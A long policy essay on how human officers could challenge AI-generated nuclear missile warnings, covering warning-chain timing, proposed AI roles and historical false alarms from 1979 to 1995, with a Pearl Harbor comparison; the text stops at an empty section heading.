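# Making AI-generated nuclear warnings contestable by human officers

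## How missile warning works, where AI enters, and how much time there is

A nuclear early warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that detects missile launches and reports a possible attack. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn and direct its nuclear forces. The crews send an assessment up the chain of command, judging whether a warning reflects a real attack and how confident they are. They can raise a false alarm by reporting an attack that is not happening, and a government that believes the report may start a nuclear war by mistake. They can also make a false dismissal by rejecting a true warning, and the government may then lose forces or leaders it could have saved.

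Computers have helped warn of nuclear attack since the 1950s, when the US Air Force built SAGE, a set of computer centres that sorted radar reports of Soviet bombers. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts its cost at roughly three times that of the Manhattan Project. Engineers wrote the rules in older programs and could explain each one. A machine-learning model learns its own patterns from examples, and its builders often cannot explain why it labelled one object "missile" and another "debris". An officer who must confirm, qualify or reject such a label before it reaches the leader needs to be able to challenge it. This ability is usually called contestability. Whether a warning officer can have it depends first on how the warning chain works and how many minutes it leaves.

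### One launch through the American chain

If a missile leaves a silo in Siberia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within seconds, according to Sankaran, and track it until the engines burn out a few minutes later. The United States relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) to do this. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that an older constellation, the Defense Support Program, stayed in service until September 2026, 56 years after its first launch. Its sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Because infrared sensors measure heat, a person or program must still work out whether the heat comes from a missile.

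After burnout the missile coasts, and it can next be detected when it rises above the horizon of a ground radar. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the polar routes, radars in Massachusetts and California look for submarine-launched missiles, and another in North Dakota tracks objects over the Arctic. A radar bounces radio waves off the object to measure its position and speed, and software uses these measurements to compute a trajectory and a likely point of impact.

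American practice looks for both kinds of evidence. The term is dual phenomenology: confirmation from two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. The case for it is statistical. Whatever fools a heat sensor will probably not fool a radar at the same moment. Say that in a given hour each sensor type has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false picture of an attack, for unrelated reasons. Both will then do so together in one hour out of a million. Now add a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fault in something the two share, such as the computer that merges their data. The joint false alarm becomes about a hundred times likelier, and nearly all of the risk now sits in the shared part. The numbers are invented, but the point survives other choices: two sensors protect against error only as far as nothing joins them further down the line. (In 1979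 the fault at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, was a training tape.)

How strictly the two-sensor rule applies is less clear than textbook accounts suggest. An alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Hays thinks SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be right if waking the president requires less evidence than declaring an attack. The difference matters because the radar may need several more minutes to detect anything.

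Sensor data go to NORAD, whose staff weigh them against the political situation and current intelligence. Saltini and colleagues describe the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, software that combines the feeds, characterises the threat, and sorts and escalates initial alerts by preset thresholds. Officers therefore see events that a program has already classed as worth attention, not raw readings. This was true before anyone proposed using machine learning.

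If the event is not dismissed as a false alarm, commanders confer over secure lines. Hays describes an escalating series of conferences. Early ones examine the warning data, a missile attack conference follows as evidence of an attack grows stronger, and an execution conference handles the orders. The participants are the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Each session follows a script. Only the president can order a launch. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that by then the leader's part may be "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

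The detailed rules on who may qualify the assessment are secret, but the order of events limits who could usefully do so. The crew of a single satellite or radar station can report that its own equipment is misbehaving, but it does not see data from the other sensors. The NORAD crew and its commander see both kinds of data and assign the level of confidence, so they are best placed to say whether a warning is real, false or doubtful. Senior officers in a conference can send a question back down or decline to escalate to the next conference. They declined to escalate over the 1979 tape, when, as Hays notes, the threat assessment conference never became a missile attack conference. The president can disbelieve everybody, but has only a spoken summary to go on. Access to the evidence thus shrinks at each step as authority grows. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite warning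 as false in 1983, was near the bottom of his chain and had access to the data.

### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other two large arsenals. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as a Cold War counterpart to the American one, with hundreds of ground, air and space nodes under a single decision-maker. Russia has had Tundra infrared satellites in orbit since 2015 and also has a ring of Voronezh radars, so it can in principle check infrared detections against radar data, as the United States does. Its published nuclear policy lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against its territory as a condition for using nuclear weapons, so the quality of its warning matters to everyone.

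China starts from a simpler system and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit, which Saltini and colleagues think lets it adopt new technology faster. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. If this adversary's estimate is about right, Chinese officers have about as much time as American ones. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), call a valuable first step. The agreement covers the decision to launch, but a leader can keep full control of that decision and still base it on a machine's assessment that nobody in the chain was able to test.

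### The clock

Sankaran gives the range of flight times as 35 minutes down to eight, depending on trajectory. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. These are compatible, since warning starts after launch and flight times vary with distance. Orbital mechanics offers a check on both ends of Sankaran's range. For a missile on the arc that needs the least speed, the flight time is

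T = √(a³/μ) · (π − β + sin β), where a = R(1 + s)/2, sin²(β/2) = (1 − s)/(1 + s) and s = sin(d/2R).

Here d is the distance over the ground, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and μ is the Earth's gravitational parameter (398,600 km³/s²). The formula leaves out the powered climb, air resistance and the Earth's rotation. It gives about 32 minutes for 10,000 km, just under 12 for 2,000 km and just under eight for 1,000 km. So 35 minutes fits a land-based missile at long range. Eight minutes is a bad but possible case, in which a submarine fires from about 1,000 km away, or from farther out on a flatter and less efficient path.

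The often-quoted figure for the warning crew, under two minutes to report, is less well supported. Sankaran gives no time for the crew and says only that the decision to retaliate "must be made in minutes". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying command systems, put the crew's time at three minutes. Two minutes is a reasonable planning assumption, but it should not be treated as a measured fact.

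The deadline is set by launch under attack, the option of launching nuclear forces on warning, before incoming warheads land. (Hays uses that phrase for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier option launch on tactical warning.) To launch before the warheads land, a president must give the order early enough for launch crews to receive it and fire. In a 2016 presidential debate, Hillary Clinton said this takes about four minutes. The table uses her figure, allows one minute for the satellite report to reach the warning crew and two for the crew to answer, and shows how much time remains before the last useful order. The radar times come from the same orbital arithmetic, which puts a missile on the 10,000 km arc 1,000 km up after about eight minutes, when a radar within about 3,300 km can detect it. The times for the president's briefing are guesses.

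| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Minutes left for doubt | Submarine missile, 8-minute flight | Minutes left for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engines ignite | 26 | Engines ignite | 4 |
| 1 | Satellite report reaches the crew | 25 | Satellite report reaches the crew | 3 |
| 2 | Crew checks the infrared data | 24 | Crew checks; a coastal radar may have a track | 2 |
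| 3 | Crew reports, on infrared evidence alone | 23 | Crew reports | 1 |
| 4 | Commanders begin to confer | 22 | Last useful order | 0 |
| 8 | First radar track possible | 18 | Impact | none |
| 10 | Crew reports again, with both sensor types | 16 | | |
| 12 | Commanders brief the president | 14 | | |
| 20 | President weighs the options | 6 | | |
| 26 | Last useful order | 0 | | |
| 30 | Impact | none | | |

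For a land-based missile, both kinds of evidence arrive at about minute ten, leaving 16 minutes for the second report, the conference, the briefing and the president's decision. If the warning crew takes five minutes to settle a dispute, nearly a third of that time is gone. For a submarine-launched missile, only one minute separates the crew's report from the last order, and no time is left if the crew takes Blair's three minutes instead of two.

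The submarine column exaggerates how quickly an attack could destroy the silos. A missile that reaches Washington in eight minutes would need longer to reach silos in Montana, so at minute eight the silos would still be intact, but the president might be dead. That danger would push commanders to wake and move the president on weaker evidence.

The deadline comes from policy. A government that gave up launching before impact could take as long as it liked to check a warning, but it would lose whatever the warheads hit. Its missiles on submarines at sea would survive. The argument for keeping the option is that an enemy may be tempted to attack if it expects to destroy missiles in their silos. Hays reports that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first detonations or ride out the attack. As long as the option remains, officers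 have to train for the short deadline.

### Three jobs for AI

"AI in nuclear warning" can mean at least three jobs, and they fail in different ways.

Detection means deciding that a flash of heat or a radar echo is a launch. Today's software does this using preset thresholds and trajectories. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls current systems semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track while people interpret. A learned model could take over part of the detection. In 2020, Raytheon engineers told Fox News, for *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*, that they were building AI into FORGE, the ground system for the next warning satellites, including a kind that compares incoming data with a database of known patterns. This was a contractor's account of unfinished work. Agahi discusses two further uses that remain proposals, matching the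 infrared signature of a suspected launch against earlier launches and scanning sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument. The second deserves more attention than it gets because it would give officers a reason to doubt a warning.

The middle job is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture or track, and classification of the result. Conventional algorithms already do this, and machine learning is being introduced. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not, in order to reduce false tracks. In *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, Edwards (2026) describes a framework whose examples include AI that helps missile warning operators identify tracked threats, but does not say whether crews use it on shift.

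More sensors will make fusion harder to avoid. The panel in AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* heard that, before the summer's retirements, the Space Force unit for missile warning drew on three infrared constellations and two types of radar. A further layer of 54 tracking satellites is under development. Hays says the older satellites passed a formal nuclear certification, a long process meant to show that a system will behave exactly as intended in a crisis. Many of the new ones have not, and he asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry. A fusion program has to set that weight each time it merges a track, and the officer may never learn what it was.

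The newest of the three is writing, in which a language model drafts or summarises the assessment that commanders read. The nearest public example is from campaign planning rather than missile warning. In November 2025 US Space Command brought more than 70 leaders together to draft a campaign order with three AI tools while staff checked the output, a method one participant called "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). Staff there had two days and many reference documents, while a warning crew has two minutes.

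Observers disagree about how far this has gone. Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is already under way, though they acknowledge inferring much of this from unclassified hints. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That shows interest, but the laboratories are testing models on research tasks and for risks, which is far from using them in a warning centre. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and argues, from contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Scharre and Depp's reading best fits the public evidence.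 The military has automated warning for decades and is developing and seeking to buy learned models that sort tracks, but nobody has shown a language model writing a nuclear warning.

### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, has published the clearest statement of what the military wants. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks companies to propose, by 24 September 2026, software that turns scattered sensor data into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, find connections that human analysts cannot, and attribute events to particular actors. It must produce "confidence-scored alerts". The value of those scores depends on how often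 past scores proved right. The software must display results within five seconds of receiving the data, though DIU would prefer two.

The description covers "space and missile threats" and does not mention nuclear warning. Military Times reported the request as a missile defence story about overworked operators with too few interceptors, while Agahi discusses it as part of the future of nuclear early warning. Agahi's reading is reasonable because the two missions share equipment. Saltini and colleagues explain that most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions. A radar track that helps a missile defence battery can also feed a warning centre, so a tool that DIU buys for missile defence could influence what nuclear warning officers believe, even if nobody decided that it should. This is an inference from the shared sensors, and nothing in the request shows such a plan.

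The latency limit matters little compared with the times in the table. Five seconds is about four per cent of a two-minute crew report, and improving it to two would save only three seconds. An officer's ability to challenge the software will not depend on its speed, but may depend on what she can do in the other 115 seconds, for which DIU sets no target. DIU does ask that the tool support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", meaning that a person takes part in each judgment, a person supervises, or no person is involved.

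DIU calls for "open standards", which concern how programs exchange data. Military Times mistakenly reported that DIU wants an open-source system. The difference affects who could inspect the system, because a product can follow open standards while its model stays closed to the officers who use it. DIU does require documentation that lets the government evaluate the algorithms and training data, which should help the people who test the system before it enters service.

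### Contesting a decision before anyone makes it

The idea of contestability comes from law. A borrower can dispute an error in a credit file, and a claimant can appeal when an agency refuses a benefit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, extended the idea to software. When a firm or public body is allowed to make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, Article 22 usually entitles that person to obtain human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision. Designers adopted the term at about the same time. In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues applied it to software that scored psychotherapists' sessions. They wanted therapists to be able to break down an overall score and record a disagreement with it.

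In nearly all of these cases, people challenge a decision after it has been made. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant can object, someone reopens the file, and if the refusal was wrong, money can repair much of the harm. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so in missile warning contestability has to mean the practical ability to question an assessment, test it against evidence and change what follows from it before it takes effect.

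When a challenge has to come before the decision, many of the assumptions lawyers and designers make no longer hold. An appellant can request documents and wait for them, but a warning officer can use only what is already on the console or arrives within seconds, so the system's builders have to guess in advance what a doubter would ask. An applicant who never appeals lets one decision about one person stand, whereas an officer who is still checking when the conference opens lets an untested assessment go forward, unless the procedure gives her a way to mark it as disputed. In law, the person objecting is usually the one the decision hurts, who has every reason to push. A warning officer belongs to the same organisation as the system she doubts, and she answers for a false dismissal as much as for a false alarm.

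To challenge the assessment on those terms, she would need four things. The first is the underlying sensor data, in a form she can take in quickly, so that she can check whether the label fits the readings. The second is provenance, a record of which sensors, data, software and people produced the assessment. Without it, she cannot tell whether two confirming sources are independent. The third is a statement of uncertainty that she can interpret under pressure. The fourth is an account of what else could have produced the same data, such as a civilian space launch or a corrupted feed.

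DIU's request includes two of the four, provenance and confidence scores, along with "transparent reasoning". It requires the tool to store and retrieve years of data, which might let an officer look up the original readings, but it does not require the alert to show them. It does not ask for rival explanations. A company could meet the listed requirements with a screen that shows, in under two seconds, one account of events, the reasoning for it, a score and a list of sources.

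## What officers relied on to reject past false alarms

No officer is known to have had to dispute a nuclear warning produced by a learned model, so the best evidence on what officers need to challenge one comes from older alarms. Declassified memoranda and a Senate inquiry document two American false alarms, in 1979 and 1980, almost minute by minute. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is known mainly from the duty officer's own account, given years later, and Russia has published no log of the 1995 false alarm caused by a Norwegian rocket. Because all four warnings were false, these cases make doubt look wiser than it is, so a fifth case is included from Hawaii in 1941, where an officer dismissed a warning that was true.

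### A simulated attack at NORAD, November 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded from inside the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*, that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive at George Washington University puts the total on the screens at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

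The attack existed only in the output of NORAD's computer system. The infrared satellites showed no launches, the radars that look for submarine-launched missiles had no tracks, and both were working normally. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see this because some sensor data reached them on lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. Brown told Carter that these officers noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds, and that NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute.

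A threat assessment conference then judged the attack spurious, in under six minutes by Brown's count. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because one times the conference's conclusion and the other NORAD's own statement. In either case, a missile from a submarine close to the coast could have landed at about the time of the assessment. Ten fighters had taken off by then, and so had the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president. Some later accounts describe a larger response, and Kimball (2019) says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* gave NATO allies the same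 assurance. Brown and the State Department both had reason to sound calm, but Brown's memorandum was classified top secret and written for a president who could check it.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. Most retellings instead blame a training tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, for instance, says a technician put the tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, a version *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes as a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

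Nothing on the screen marked the data as a simulation, and records of the data's source were still incomplete the following March. The officers could reject the alarm without that information because they could check the sensors directly. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

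The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start. That may be true, but the National Security Archive describes relations at the time as already difficult, and Brown gave Carter only technical reasons for the officers' doubt.

In two smaller incidents the next spring, officers quickly rejected false data because they knew where it came from. On 6 March 1980 NORAD ran a test with one of its warning satellites. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the organisers briefed every user 72 hours ahead, switched on test lights in the command centre and kept everyone on one telephone line. An operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and the test data went out as real. (The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator; William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, blamed the instruction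 sent to him.) Everybody knew at once what had happened, and no forces moved. On 5 March, a new radar site under test had matched a simulated target to a real object. NORAD dismissed that report immediately too, because the site had not yet entered service and its reports did not count as valid warning.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD used to send messages continuously to the other command posts to show that the lines worked. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the summer of 1980, a failing circuit in the device that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives the fullest account.

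At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then filled again. Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that SAC's count went from two to 200 and, six minutes after the first false display, stood at 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed, which must have been easy to disbelieve.

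Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts rejected the data for three reasons. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts' screens showed different numbers when they should have matched. The sensor check was the strongest reason because it bore directly on whether anyone had fired a missile. The mismatch between screens was more useful for locating the fault because it pointed to the lines out of NORAD.

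Access to sensor data was more complicated in June 1980 than in 1979. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and the newer coastal radars, as well as NORAD's processed version. The fact sheet President Carter read, which his national security adviser forwarded to the Pentagon (Brzezinski, 1980), states that these direct feeds gave no sign of hostile launches. *3/6 June False Indications*, Captain Victor Budura's talking paper for NORAD, likewise lists no detections by any sensor. But the northern radars reported only to NORAD, so when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles detected by those radars, SAC had no direct feed to check. It could note that the satellites had detected none of the launches, or phone NORAD in Colorado.

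NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack throughout, so its officers knew there was none. But they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. The two headquarters combined what each knew in a telephone call.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people recognised the false indication within two to three minutes. The alert at SAC still lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. As a routine precaution, this triggered the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the conference went back to the raw data from the warning sensors, which again showed no launches.

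Hart and Goldwater praised the crews but also noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that arrived in the middle of the stray data. Nobody could answer that from the incident, and the question remains the best objection to calling June 1980 a success. Brown had a similar worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one.

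Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. A program meant to catch a repeat of the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again and ran them for 17 minutes. NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays.

The repairs show what officers had lacked. NORAD installed a display of its own outgoing messages and changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like a warning. Warnings could now go out only if NORAD's commander released them. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first. The Joint Chiefs also ordered commands not to move forces on a computer-generated warning unless direct sensor data confirmed it.

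Practice also helped officers reject false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America, about two a week. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, and none turned out to be an attack. Two of those four came from something real that the sensors had detected, not from a computer fault. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon took a falling rocket body for a missile launch, and in March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise. In either case, comparing the screen with the raw data would only have confirmed that something was there.

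Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the count to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's briefing book dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour fits June better, since UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. in Colorado, which is 5 a.m. in Washington. The failing chip also produced numbers like 2,200, and Odom is on record as having listened in on the June conference. Gates may have merged two nights. In either year, the report that other sensors showed no launches reached Brzezinski before he called Carter.

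### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Checking the raw sensor data could not settle the Soviet alarm as easily as the two American ones, because the Soviet sensor itself was wrong, while the American faults occurred between the sensors and the screen.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the ground station south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen displayed a warning that a missile had been launched from an American base. Warnings of four more launches followed. The computer gave the information its highest reliability rating.

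The Soviet satellites were new, and PBS explains that they detected launches differently from American ones. American satellites looked straight down at the Earth, so they also picked up fires and sunlit clouds. The Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the planet, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This should have reduced false alarms. But close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The software misclassified the flashes as missile exhaust. Engineers later added a comparison with a second satellite in a different orbit, from which the same clouds would not shine in the same way.

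In interviews, chiefly with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 and with the BBC in 2013, Petrov gave four reasons for rejecting the alarm.

The number of missiles was the first. He had learned to expect that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles at once, and he told Hoffman that nobody starts a war with five. This was an argument from what Soviet officers believed about American plans. It had nothing to do with the quality of the data, and a different belief would have made the same five missiles frightening. (A later section works out how far it should have moved the odds.)

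He also had no confirmation from radar. Radar needs at least eight minutes or so to pick up an intercontinental missile, and by Hoffman's account Petrov reached his decision in about five. If so, radar would have shown nothing yet even if the missiles were real. The lack of confirmation became evidence of a false alarm only afterwards, though retellings often present it as decisive.

Petrov, an engineer who had worked on the system's operating instructions, also distrusted the system itself. It had entered service the year before, and he thought the authorities had rushed it. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because it had passed nearly thirty levels of checking so cleanly. Operators who watched the satellite's picture by eye reported seeing no missile, but under the rules they were a support service and the duty officer had to go by the computer.

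Petrov said that he was never sure the alarm was false, and put the chances at about even. He still telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm without qualification, so they received a firmer judgment than the one he held. If he had been wrong, the leadership would have lost the several minutes before radar showed the missiles. He told the BBC that he knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

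Petrov had less power than the popular title "the man who saved the world" implies. He could report the warning as genuine or as a malfunction, but he could not launch missiles or stop a launch. Other officers, the general staff and the leadership stood between his report and any order. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no Soviet decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single source. Bruce Blair thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. The evidence does not settle this, since nobody can know what the Soviet leadership would have done with a confirmed warning in autumn 1983, one of the tensest of the Cold War. It is fair to say that Petrov stopped the warning at the stage where it was easiest to stop.

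A general praised Petrov that night and promised him a reward. Investigators then criticised him for leaving the duty log blank, and he answered that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Petrov said that the army neither punished nor rewarded him, though in some retellings it dismissed him, and that a reward would have meant holding someone responsible for the faults in the satellites. He retired early, partly to look after his sick wife. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, and most of his honours came from abroad. Another officer at the station might reasonably have concluded from his treatment that filling in the log took priority.

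### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators on the Kola Peninsula saw a single fast object climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. Its speed and stage separation resembled those of a submarine-launched Trident missile.

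Petrov's best argument, that a real attack would involve many more missiles, could not rule out the lone Norwegian rocket detected in 1995. Russian planners feared that an attack might open with one missile, whose warhead would explode high above the country and blind the radars before the main force arrived.

The Andøya rocket's radar track was evidence against an attack. Early in a flight, a missile could still land in many places. GAO calls this range of possible impact points the threat fan in its discussion of one of the Soviet training launches of March 1980, when the fan had seemed to reach the United States. The fan narrows as a radar collects more measurements, and the Andøya rocket's was narrowing towards the sea around Svalbard, away from Russia. Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that the Russians needed about eight minutes to establish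 this, shortly before the deadline for a decision to launch. Russia's warning satellites could also have shown whether missiles had been launched from silos in the United States, but the public accounts do not establish how much weight anyone gave them.

In December 1994, Norway told some thirty governments, including Russia's, about the upcoming launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. When the crew saw an unidentified track weeks later, the Russian state already had the correct explanation. By contrast, everyone at a console during the American test of March 1980 knew about it in advance.

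President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. How serious the incident was is disputed. Some observers suspected that Yeltsin, whose war in Chechnya was going badly, welcomed the chance to look vigilant. Because no log has been published, the eight minutes and the deadline rest on what Russian officers told Western researchers, and both figures deserve less confidence than Brown's for 1979.

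### A true warning dismissed, Hawaii 1941

Just after 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating an army radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. They picked up a group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. Lockard thought the echo was the largest he had ever seen on the set. They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where most of the staff had left for breakfast. At about 7:20 the call reached Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was on only his second shift there.

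Tyler had a good explanation. He knew American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning. He had heard Hawaiian music on the radio while driving to work, and a friend had told him the station broadcast overnight when bombers were flying in so their navigators could home in on the signal. He told the operators not to worry about it. The first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor shortly before eight.

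His reasoning was reasonable and partly correct, since twelve B-17s were on the way and arrived in the middle of the raid. But he did not test the explanation against the data. The first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft, and an echo larger than any the operators had seen was a poor match for twelve bombers. The operators did not give him an estimate of numbers, and he did not ask for one. He could not see the echo, and the operators who could see it did not know that bombers were expected. He also had no equipment that could tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one, and little training in what the centre was for. He testified to army and congressional inquiries, and the army did not punish him.

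Tyler and Petrov reasoned in much the same way. Each had an unusual report from a new kind of sensor whose operators were still learning how it behaved, and each preferred a harmless explanation that fitted what he already believed. Petrov's explanation happened to be right, but that does not show that his method was better. He did have one advantage, because a second sensor system would soon reveal the mistake if he was wrong. Tyler had only one radar, which continued to track the aircraft until the surrounding hills hid them about twenty minutes after his call.

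### The five cases against the four needs

The table checks each case against the four things a warning officer needs. It also includes the March 1980 test, the only incident settled by provenance. "Did the work" means that officers relied on it in making their decision, whether or not they were right. Most of the successes are in the sensor column, but in both American alarms the sensors helped only because the raw data travelled by a path the fault had not affected. Stated confidence did not decide any of the cases. The only machine rating in the table, shown on Petrov's screen in 1983, was the highest possible, and it was wrong.

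| Case | Sensor data | Provenance | Uncertainty | Rival explanations | What did the work, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Satellites and radars quiet, on direct lines | Missing; the display did not mark the data as a test | Little part | A fault, suspected but not identified | Sensor data: doubt in about a minute, a ruling in six to eight |
| Satellite test, 6 March 1980 | Little part | Users briefed 72 hours ahead, test lights on | Little part | The test itself, known to all | Provenance: at once |
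| NORAD, June 1980 | Satellites and coastal radars quiet, on direct lines | Screens disagreed, which pointed to NORAD's outgoing messages | NORAD reported no confidence in the displays on 6 June | A fault, identified later | Sensor data: two to three minutes, though the first alert lasted 33 |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Satellite fooled by sunlight; radars could not yet see | New system, which Petrov knew and distrusted | Machine: highest reliability. Petrov: about even | A satellite fault, favoured because there were only five missiles | Rival explanation: about five minutes to report, 23 to be sure |
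| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Radar track led away from Russia | Norway's notice never reached the crew | Not on record | A research rocket, unknown to the crew | Sensor data: about eight minutes |
| Opana, December 1941 | Very large echo, seen by the operators but not by Tyler | No way to tell friend from enemy | None stated | Expected B-17s, never tested against the echo | Rival explanation, wrongly: a moment to accept, about half an hour to disprove |

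## Access to the underlying sensor data

During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had to find out whether any satellite or radar had detected a missile, and none had. A mistake by a learned classifier will usually be harder to catch, because the sensors will have detected something real, such as a wildfire or a space launch, and the software will have mislabeled it. To dispute the label, an officer needs to know what the sensor readings look like and how much of the original data remains by the time the label reaches her screen.

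### What the sensors record

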